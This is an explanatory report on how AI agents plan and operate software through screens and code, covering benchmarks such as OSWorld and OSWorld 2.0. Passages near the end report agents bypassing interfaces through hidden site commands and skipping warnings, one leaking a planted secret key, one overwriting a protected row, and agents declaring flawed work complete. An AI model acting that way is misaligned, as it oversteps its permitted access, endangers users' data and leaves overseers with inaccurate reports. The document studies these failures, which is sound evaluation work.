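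A model that produces one token at a time can still plan. MuZero plans, and it also outputs one move at a time, based on past observations. Developers now train language models to predict text and also use reinforcement learning to reward whole answers that succeed. Even a model trained only to predict text may represent later words internally. A researcher quoted in the forum post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gave the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. Predicting "An" instead of "A" is easier if the model already represents "astronomer".

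Next-token training could still be a poor way to learn to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued this in 2024 using a set of paths leading out from a central point, with the goal at the end of one path. The right first step becomes clear only after tracing that path back from the goal, and next-token predictors struggled to find it. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular model looks ahead.

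### Plans inside networks that have no planner

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that was also among Gato's tasks. The network was trained by reinforcement learning and had no separate model of the rules or search program. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Classifiers given only the board did much worse.

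Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends at once, and sometimes changed when they turned out to be blocked. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans they could read from the network affected its behaviour by altering them. In specially designed levels, they changed the network's internal activity to favour a longer route over the short one the agent normally took. Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the longer way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. This is good evidence that the plans guided the agent's actions. The work refutes the general claim that a network needs a built-in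 planner to plan, but most of it concerned one game, and the network was not a language model.

The best-known evidence that language models plan ahead comes from rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". They found that internal activity at the line break, before the model began the second line, already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time, and the rest of its wording often changed too.

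The model had therefore chosen a word in advance and written towards it, although only a line ahead. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other poems or their method had missed the plan.

Later work suggests that some other models share Claude's ability, but not all. *What's the Plan?* (2026) found evidence of rhyme planning in 23 openly available models, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that most open models hold information about the rhyme at the line break without acting on it there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. The paper found such planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models over very short distances, as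 in choosing "an" before "accountant", and it improved with model size. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Language models do plan internally, but the evidence so far covers only a few words, far short of planning a day's work.

### Written reasoning as search

A model that writes out its reasoning can plan without holding the whole plan in its internal activity. It can write down a possible action, predict the result and, if there is a problem, try another action. Each sentence becomes part of the text that determines the next one. The model can therefore choose an action for its consequences even though it depends only on earlier text, because that text includes predictions of those consequences.

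*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in Gemini 3 Pro. Summaries of its reasoning on Blocksworld showed it tracing which blocks lay on top of the one it needed, listing them and working out the order in which to move them. When it succeeded, it used a steady ratio of about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest possible plan, as one would expect if it worked through the plan step by step. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when the open model QwQ-32B solved Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the problem, it typically used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for the plain version.

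It's less clear how much of this writing is search. MuZero compares many alternatives and keeps a running average for each. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then rebuilt, which requires tracking the blocks carefully but not comparing alternatives. Bohnet and colleagues could not rule out that the model was repeating a familiar pattern. When they placed two goal blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer clear the towers independently, its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. On the largest problems, it tended to fail completely instead of finding a slightly worse plan.

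Written reasoning therefore undermines the claim that language models can only react, even if some of it follows known methods. A person who applies a known method to a new problem and works out each result before acting is also planning.

### When the rules and the goal are unclear

A more lasting objection is that these puzzles leave out much of what makes planning hard in ordinary life. The prompt gives every permitted action and its effects, the whole starting position and a goal that a program can check. Someone organising an office move has to find out which suppliers are reliable, what the staff will put up with and what would count as a good result. They can start planning only once they have provisional answers to some of these questions.

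*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) shows that performance can fall when a language model has to act through tools, even if the rules remain available. In one condition, a model received a full description of a problem and wrote a complete plan. In the other, an agent used tools to look up the rules, inspect the situation and act, and any impermissible action ended the attempt. The second condition was in principle no harder, because the agent could have looked everything up and written a full plan before acting. Yet the best success rate on solvable problems fell from 78% to 40%. Agents changed the situation much more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from impermissible actions. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. The experiment shows that writing a good plan and acting sensibly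 are separate skills, although the best current agents would probably do better, since the models tested included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The objection applies to MuZero too. Unlike language models in Blocksworld tests, MuZero had to learn the effects of its moves for itself, but it needed enormous amounts of practice, and the game always supplied the score. Solving puzzles with stated rules shows that a system can work out consequences it has the means to predict. Testing whether it can plan without being told the rules requires different tasks, such as the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 or real work in which some requirements emerge only along the way.

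## From ACT-1 to today's models: operating software through its screen

Unlike a Blocksworld prompt, a computer screen does not list every permitted action. To correct a figure in a spreadsheet, an agent has to find the cell, work out how the program takes input and check whether the change went through. An agent that learns to do this could work across many programs, because people operate almost all workplace software with a mouse and keyboard. Gato, by contrast, needed recordings from each kind of game and robot it controlled.

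### What ACT-1 demonstrated

In September 2022, four months after Gato, a start-up called Adept announced a model meant to exploit this. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) described a large transformer that operated a web browser in response to typed requests, and included short videos of it at work. In one, a user asked for a house in Houston for a family of four, for at most $600,000, and the model used a property site to find one. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* described several others. In one, ACT-1 searched Craigslist for a refrigerator under $1,000 and then wrote to the seller through Gmail. In another, it added a spreadsheet column with a mistake in the formula, which it corrected after the user typed a hint.

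A Chrome extension connected ACT-1 to the browser. It converted the visible part of a page into a custom format, which Adept intended to work across websites, and the model chose an element to act on, such as a button to click or a box to type in. ACT-1 therefore did not need to locate a button by its position on the screen, but the extension worked only inside the browser.

Adept sped up the videos and published no success rates, so viewers could not tell how often the model failed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a commentary written at the launch, pointed out that people who use an agent for work they cannot do themselves, such as organising data in a program they don't know, may have no way to tell whether the agent did it correctly. Better models have not removed this problem.

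### From page elements to pixels

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could use any program visible on a screen. Anthropic had trained it to interpret screenshots and count how many pixels the cursor had to move to reach its target. This early version was slow and easily distracted. According to TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two screenshots, and it once stopped in the middle of a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

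OpenAI followed in 2025 with Operator, which had a consumer interface, while Anthropic offered its version as a developer toolkit. Agents improved quickly that year. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports scores of 71.0% for OpenAI's CUA-o3 and 88.2% for its own UI-TARS-2 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites.

By late 2026 the leading general-purpose models could operate software through its screen without a specialised version. The same agent can also operate very different programs. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) describes entering one agent, built on Google's Gemini Flash models, in four computer-vision competitions. The researchers wrote a new application for each competition but kept the agent's instructions and its keyboard and mouse actions the same.

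### One step, from screenshot to result

*UI-Mate* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes an open model with 27 billion parameters and the program that connects it to a computer. At step *t*, the model produces

(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π( · | *x*, *h*ₜ, *o*ₜ ).

Here *x* is the user's instruction, *h*ₜ is the record of recent steps and *o*ₜ is the current screenshot. The policy π outputs written reasoning, *r*ₜ, and an action, *a*ₜ. Suppose the instruction is to enter a missing total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet, and the three cells above it contain 310, 95 and 45.

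The agent first needs an observation, which for UI-Mate is a screenshot. Other agents receive the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen buttons, text boxes and other elements that operating systems and browsers maintain for screen readers. The tree gives exact text and names, but it may leave out anything a program draws itself, such as the entire grid in some spreadsheets. A screenshot includes everything a person would see, but the model has to read the figures from pixels.

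The next step is grounding, which means turning "cell C5" into a place on the screen. UI-Mate gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid over the image. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the grid point (400, 500) is pixel (768, 540). A mistake in this conversion misplaces every click. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that its service shrank images for the Claude 4.6 models if they exceeded 1.15 million pixels. A full screenshot of this screen has 2.07 million, so it would shrink to roughly 1,430 by 800. Text 12 pixels high would shrink to about 9, and the scaffold might expect coordinates on the original scale. Anthropic advises developers to shrink the image themselves before sending it.

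The model then chooses an action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or waiting. One response can contain several actions, for example clicking on cell C5, typing 450 and pressing Enter. In Tencent's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.83 actions per response. Batching actions saves time, but the model gets no new screenshot until the whole batch has run, so if the first click lands on C4, the number goes into the wrong cell.

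UI-Mate's desktop program carries out the action. On a Mac, it uses the accessibility system to identify what is at the chosen point. If that is a button, the program activates it directly, which compensates for slightly misplaced clicks. Otherwise, it simulates a mouse click. It then waits for the screen to settle and takes the next screenshot. The median step in one run took about three seconds, two of them for the model's response.

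The agent also uses that next screenshot to check its work. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, a guide for developers, recommended telling the model to evaluate each step and continue only after confirming that it worked. This catches a total in the wrong cell, but not mistakes that look right. In one of Tencent's tasks, UI-Mate had to choose which bullet a game character fires. It changed one copy of the character in one level instead of the reusable template. The two operations look almost identical on the screen, and the agent treated the task as finished.

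Long tasks make it hard for an agent to keep a full record of its earlier steps. In Tencent's longest runs, UI-Mate kept up to 40 recent steps as text but only the five latest screenshots, and a summary replaced the oldest steps. So a number from an early screen was available later only if the model had written it down.

### Training by imitation, then by trial and error

Tencent trained UI-Mate in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce recorded computer use. As with Gato, the loss covered only the agent's own output, in this case its written reasoning and actions, and not the screenshots.

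Recordings of office work are much scarcer than text, so developers produce most of them with other agents. The Tencent team generated tasks and files, ran agents on simulated desktops and kept a run only if a judging model found evidence for every required result. It added recordings of people at work, partly because agents can only produce examples of tasks they can already do. Simulated desktops can produce recordings very quickly. In *OSGym* (2025), 1,024 of them running in parallel yielded about 1,420 recorded attempts a minute.

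A recording of clicks does not show the reasons for them, so ByteDance asked people to speak their thoughts aloud as they worked and turned the transcripts into written reasoning for its model to learn from. An earlier attempt to add the reasoning afterwards had failed because the annotators' original thoughts were nearly impossible to reconstruct. Tencent nevertheless had a teacher model add reasoning to finished human recordings, and its agent, UI-Mate, outperformed ByteDance's on the Windows tasks that both companies used. Live commentary therefore does not seem to be essential, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

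A more basic weakness of imitation is that errors compound, so it works well for short sequences but struggles with long tasks (*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, 2026). Experts seldom open the wrong menu, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one. ByteDance partly solved this by having people supervise live runs and either accept each action the model proposed or substitute a better one. This produced examples of recovery from the model's own mistakes.

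In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a program inspects the simulated desktop after each attempt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Tencent ran several attempts at each task and compared them. If attempt *i* has outcome *R*ᵢ and takes *T*ᵢ steps, every step in it receives the credit

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − ( Σ *T*ⱼ*R*ⱼ ) / ( Σ *T*ⱼ ),

where the sums run over all attempts at that task. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. Suppose two attempts succeed in 20 steps each and two fail after 60 steps each. The fraction is 40/160, or 0.25, so each successful step gets +0.75 and each failed step gets −0.25. Subtracting the ordinary success rate of 0.5 would give +0.5 and −0.5, and the 120 failed steps would outweigh the 40 successful ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the comparison provides no information,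 and the team discards the group.

The method depends on the quality of the checks. When the Tencent team audited checks that had already passed its first filter, about 18% still did not match the instruction. Some required exact wording, some tested nothing meaningful and some tested the wrong object. *OSReward* (2026) also points out that many real tasks have no outcome that a program can check. For open-ended web tasks, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 to judge whether attempts had succeeded. The judge approved too many failures, but training still improved the agent. ByteDance's explanation is that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps, which deserve the reward.

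Reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2's score on Online-Mind2Web from 83.7% to 88.2%. The model's score on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, also rose from 64.6% to 73.3%, although most of this training took place in browsers. Skills in one graphical interface seem to carry over to another, whereas Gato had shown little benefit from unrelated tasks. UI-TARS-2 also wrote less reasoning per step on browser tasks as training went on, presumably because it could more often predict the right action without deliberating.

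### The office test of December 2026

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports what the best models can now do with these skills. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wrote 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each task, the agent gets a short brief and some files in a real online folder. It can take screenshots, click, type, scroll and switch tabs, and it can combine several actions in one call. It receives no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns, or 170 if the agent has to deliver a second file, and the time limit is two hours.

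A program with no AI model in it then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. If the task were to fill in a missing total in a spreadsheet, for example, the program would check that the total is correct and that the other cells have not changed. Because the program grades the finished work, the agent can use any sequence of clicks to complete it.

Three models scored 98%. The table shows the top four, all at their highest reasoning setting.

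| Model | Average score, all 52 tasks | Average score without two line-following tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | 1.5 |

The times include only how long the model takes to produce its output, not how long the browser takes to respond. Two tasks that require following a drawn line account for more than 80% of the points each of these models lost. Opus lost points only on those two, so it must have earned only about half the credit on them. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but found no fair tasks that would separate the top models by how well they use the browser.

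Most of the remaining losses came from misreading the screen. In an audit of seven models, reading errors caused 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. Five of the models, including Terra, Sol and Opus, lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving. Cursor placement, which Anthropic had to train carefully in 2024, is no longer the obstacle in this kind of work.

The agents were much worse at recognising their mistakes. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. Many of these attempts may have contained only a small error, and the reports were not necessarily dishonest. An agent that reads 3 as 8 will probably copy the wrong number and then find that its copy matches what it read. Repeating the task often doesn't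 help. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time. Catching such errors therefore requires a check that does not depend on the same model reading the same screen, which is the difficulty that The Algorithmic Bridge raised about ACT-1.

The 98% is also a partial score, the average share of requirements met, and full completion can be much lower. In August, the Tencent team published OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 longer office tasks that use 41 applications, mostly simulated versions of programs such as Slack and Salesforce. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, had a partial score of 87.7% but fully completed 71% of the tasks. UI-Mate had a partial score of 76.9% and fully completed 41%. It often did most of a job and then left a field empty or failed to send a final notification. A colleague who relies on that notification gets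 little from the rest of the work. Newer models would probably do better. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that agents still fell short on public websites while claiming that they could do the tasks.

Some failures on longer jobs occur because the instruction omits details, such as where a company keeps its templates or how it names its files. UI-Mate can use a recorded demonstration as a guide, a more elaborate form of the coaching that Adept showed with its spreadsheet hint. On 33 OSWorkerBench tasks, a single demonstration of the exact task raised the rate of full completion from 17.2% to 35.4%. Early results with demonstrations of similar tasks were less stable.

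### The same work through code

Artificial Analysis also gave the models the office tasks without a browser. The briefs and files were the same, but the models could only run code, view images and end the task. A short program can read a cell's exact contents and write a new value, so the agent rarely has to interpret pixels. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a set of 25 longer banking tasks, code reduced Terra's costs by about 80%. One reason code costs less is that a single program can change thousands of cells, whereas an agent working through the screen has to process a new image after every few actions.

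Agents sometimes do better through the screen than through code. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of 343 tasks in 14 applications through the screen and 67.2% through the command line, where it typed commands and ran programs instead of clicking. The command line was much faster, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 622 through the screen. On OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, coding agents scored about 25 to 28 points below the same models working through the screen (*Towards Universal Digital Agents*, 2026).

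*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite on 45 phone tasks, where every command-line agent beat every screen agent by a wide margin. But the researchers had assembled the tasks to show the command line's advantages, and their command-line agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used much smaller open models. The result is therefore weak evidence about the interfaces themselves.

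*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) offers a reason for the mixed results. Agents did best on the screen when the interface showed the steps of the work, and with commands when someone had written reliable ones for everything the task needed. Where agents using commands fell short, repairing the commands made up much of the difference. Code works especially well for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files because widely used software libraries can already read and edit them.

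### Whether avoiding the interface is the same ability

Whether an agent works through the screen or through code matters when judging what else it could do, because a score earned through code does not predict performance where code is unavailable. UI-TARS-2 answered 29.6% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, when it had extra tools, but only 7.0% when it had to work through the screen. The method also changes how many actions a task needs, as with the customer records that a short script could copy. It makes no difference to someone who only needs a correct total in a spreadsheet, and a grader that checks only the file gives the same score whether the agent clicked on the cell or edited the file.

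The two abilities overlap, though. ByteDance trained one model to search for information both through the screen alone and with added tools. That model did better on screen-only tasks than one trained only on the screen, despite having half as much screen-only practice. Knowing how to break a search into steps helps with either interface. Reading small text and finding the right button are separate skills, which an agent that works only through code never has to use.

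An interface also contains information and restrictions that code may bypass. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) mentions coloured warnings and disabled buttons, which can signal to an agent that it is about to make a mistake. For example, an accounting program might reject an invoice dated in a closed month, while a script that writes directly to the database might not. People can also watch a screen agent work and stop it. *ClawGUI* (2026) says that users cannot see what is happening or intervene during command-line operations.

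The same survey cites an estimate that 60% to 80% of business workflows are reachable only through graphical interfaces. The estimate dates from 2018 and is probably too high now, because software companies have since opened many of their products to other programs. Agents can still use some software only through its screen, including many phone apps, older internal tools, and programs that run on a remote computer and send back only an image.

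Whether an agent can use code depends on its access as well as on the software. An agent can edit an Excel workbook with code if it has the file. If a client has shared the workbook for editing in a browser but blocked downloads, the agent may have only the screen. The assistant in *ClawGUI* therefore uses commands where an application supports them and the screen everywhere else. This seems the most practical design for a generalist agent, since code is cheaper and more exact, but some programs can only be operated through the screen.

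## OSWorld: desktop tasks that take minutes and desktop tasks that take hours

The best AI agents now complete most desktop tasks that take a person a few minutes, but fewer than half of those that take hours. Much of the evidence comes from OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, two tests led by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. On OSWorld's short tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. On OSWorld 2.0's long tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest published result, with 41.7% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.9%. Steel.dev, a website that collects such results, also lists a partial score of 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks.

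Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 result for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The nearest substitute is Agents' Last Exam, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. Snorkel AI, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, gives pass rates on the current version of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2. But agents are also allowed to use typed commands and code in that test, and graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks.

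### A real desktop and a check on the result

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop with ordinary programs, such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Each attempt runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset to a saved state afterwards. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with files already open. At each step the agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. It can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible.

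A program then checks the final state of the machine. If the instruction is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser, the program retrieves the browser's cookie data and looks for any from Amazon. The agent scores 1 for success, 0 for failure, and in some cases a fraction for partial success. It also scores 1 for recognising that a task is impossible. Some earlier tests compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, which penalised other valid ways of completing the task. Checking the result takes more work, and Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions to do it.

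The best model of early 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. On tasks that combined several programs, no model exceeded 6.57%. The agents had trouble locating where to click, repeated actions that had failed, and could not handle unexpected windows. They also had little knowledge of how particular programs behave.

### From 12% to 86%

The test itself caused part of the early gap. A check can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a task that relies on a live website can break when the site changes. In July 2025 the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, which corrected more than 300 faults in the tasks and moved the test to Amazon's cloud computers, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Scores from before and after this release are therefore not strictly comparable. Later tests also allowed agents more steps. Xie and colleagues stopped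 them after 15, whereas Fable 5 could take 100.

These changes cannot explain most of the rise from 12% to 86%. Fable 5 achieved its score from screenshots alone, without an accessibility tree or actions written as code. An agent system from the company Intelligence-Indeed reached 90.2% by August.

The 86% score is well above the human figure, but it does not show that agents match skilled workers, because the people in the 2024 study were computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before. Someone who edits spreadsheets every day would presumably do better than a student opening LibreOffice for the first time. The students also took the test before it was repaired, so faults in the test may have caused some of their failures.

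The tasks are also small. The median task took a person about two minutes, and the average task involved 1.35 applications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Workers do many such tasks in a day, but they also have to decide which ones are necessary, carry information from one to the next, and notice when a later document contradicts an earlier one.

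### Jobs with a median length of 1.6 hours

In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 tasks designed to test this kind of work. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, such as clicks and keystrokes, compared with about 30 in the earlier test. The researchers excluded tasks that were long only because they repeated an action or combined unrelated errands. Copying 1,000 customer records by hand, the earlier example of a long task that needs little planning, would not qualify.

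The team built its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Real sites change their layouts and block automated visitors. Building its own versions avoided these problems and let the team control what happened during a task. In ten of the tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working and may change what it has to do. In six, the agent should stop and consult a simulated user, a language model with access to a limited set of facts.

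About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who learned about each field from tutorials, documentation and experiments with the software. They also drew on online discussions and their own work experience. Only a few tasks came from interviews with practitioners, because the interviews were expensive. The tasks carefully imitate professional work, but they may miss difficulties that only practitioners would know about.

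Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, most of which a program can verify in the final files and websites. A task is fully complete only if every checkpoint passes. A language model judges some qualities that are hard to verify with a program, such as whether an email suits its context, but these judgments make up only 11.5% of the total score.

At launch, the best configuration was Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, allowed to combine several actions in one step. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 per task. The step limit mattered more for some models than others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* shows that Opus 4.7, which took one action at a time, rose from a partial score of 20.3% after 150 steps to 49.1% after 500. GPT-5.5, which combined its actions, rose only from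 46.7% to 49.5%, so more steps would probably not have helped it.

Scores have since risen quickly. The table shows a selection of the results that Steel.dev has collected.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
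| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, at launch |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab, at launch |

The rows are not fully comparable, because a new release in August changed some tasks and their grading, and companies chose their own settings. But when several organisations tested the same model, their partial scores were close. Opus 5 scored 70.6% in Anthropic's run and 68.3% in Snorkel AI's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 63% in two runs and 65.7% on the offline subset. These differences of two or three points are much smaller than the rise since June, so most of that rise is probably real. The effect of Anthropic's changes on Fable 5.1's result is harder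 to judge. Without that result, the best rate of full completion is about 32%.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must claim expenses for a trip to the NeurIPS conference and a talk at Stanford. From a few sentences of instruction, the agent learns that the receipts are in the user's email, the bank account can confirm the charges, and an earlier expense report contains the user's personal details. The company's travel policy is already open on the screen.

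In the run the researchers describe, the agent began with the policy. By step 9 it had found the accounting code for each type of expense, such as conference flights and daily allowances. It then searched the email account for receipts. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, listed $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for a service fee, $247.38 for taxes and a total of $2,353.99. The agent had to enter only the total.

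At step 139 the agent opened the earlier expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appeared nowhere else. At step 249 it filtered the bank account by travel and compared four charges with the receipts. It then wrote a short program to assemble three supporting documents. It began to fill in the new claim at step 290, 281 steps after reading the accounting codes. It entered five expenses, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

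The run received a partial score of 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. It had used every source correctly at some point and produced a claim that looked finished, but a finance department might well send it back. Under full completion, the attempt counts as a failure, the same as one in which the agent did nothing. Both scores are useful here, because the partial score shows how much of the work the agent did, while full completion shows whether the user could have left it unsupervised.

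### How small errors add up

The earlier formula for independent, unrepaired errors shows how the same agent could do well on the first OSWorld and badly on the second. With 99.5% accuracy per step, its chance of completing a task is

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86 for 30 steps, and

0.995³¹⁸ ≈ 0.20 for 318 steps.

The results happen to be close to Fable 5's 86% on the short tasks and Opus 4.8's 20.6% on the long ones. But those scores come from different models, and the step counts are averages for certain agents, so the calculation only illustrates how an error rate that hardly matters in a short task can ruin a long one.

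Opus 4.8's scores on OSWorld 2.0 imply that its errors cluster, so that it gets nearly everything right in some tasks and much less in others. If it passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would pass all 27 in a typical task about once in 11 million attempts. It actually did so in about one task in five. Errors cluster partly because tasks differ in difficulty and partly because a single early mistake, such as misreading a budget limit, can spoil many later entries.

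Agents can also repair mistakes, which matters more as tasks get longer. If the agent in the example caught and fixed half of its errors, its chance of success would rise from 86% to 93% over 30 steps, but from 20% to 45% over 318. Agents seldom tried this in June, when recovering from errors and repairing earlier work made up less than 7% of the activity of every model the researchers examined.

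GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But some short tasks were also hard, for reasons unrelated to length. Of the tasks a skilled person could do in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning that the five models compared had an average partial score below 0.3. Success therefore depended less on human working time than it does in the software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

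### Where long desktop tasks go wrong

The 2024 agents often failed because they clicked in the wrong place. By June 2026, XLANG Lab found that agents could usually operate the programs and write code, but failed mainly because they lost track of what the task required. For example, an agent might read that a file needs a certain name or format, then fail to follow that rule when it saves the file hundreds of steps later. The researchers blame this partly on many agents keeping information only in their compressed reasoning, which could lose a detail before the agent needed it.

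Agents have a related problem with information that arrives during a task. In one task, an agent has to complete a purchase order form according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager allows an exception for a camera, raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000, and changes the approved supplier, so some entries that were correct become wrong. Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. MiniMax M3, a weaker model, found most of the early rules and some of the corrections but never combined them into a consistent form.

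Some agents guess when they should ask. In one task, a student visa application requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate on the desktop shows $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 completed the questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked the user about the missing $6,000. When a new certificate appeared, the agent noticed that the file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, so it asked again. This suggests that current models can ask at the right time, even if they don't do it reliably.

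Agents also submitted work without checking the properties that matter, as in the expense claim. Some noticed a problem but carried on without changing their plan. In another task, an agent reconstructed a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in the design program FreeCAD. It compared its model with a reference picture instead of measuring the part, rewrote its program twice and confirmed that the finished file existed. The bracket looked plausible, but its main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored only 0.35.

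One difficulty comes from the observe-act loop. On a hotel booking site, an advertisement moves around the screen while the agent decides where to click. By the time the agent clicks the close button, the button has moved. A person can follow it with the mouse, but an agent that works from separate screenshots cannot, however carefully it reasons about each one. Responding faster or watching the screen continuously would help.

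XLANG Lab's analysis covers models from the first half of 2026, and the newest agents presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But even Fable 5.1, which met 77.9% of the requirements on average, still left something undone or wrong in 58.3% of the tasks.

An agent can also earn full marks while behaving badly. GPT-5.5 repeatedly had trouble with the moving advertisement, so it searched the website's code for hidden commands and used one to open the checkout page directly. It received full marks, although such a shortcut can skip a site's warnings. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for uploading a programming project, even though it also uploaded a secret access key that the researchers had planted as a test. It had seen the key twice. Separate safety checks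 caught the leak but did not affect the main score.

Scoring errors sometimes lower agents' scores. In Opus 4.7's run on the visa application, the remaining lost points came from a fault in how the checking program compared answers. The researchers had audited every task with automated tests, human attempts and trial runs by leading models, but some faults remained, as in the first OSWorld. This suggests that a difference of a few percentage points between two agents may mean little.

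### Whether computer use is solved

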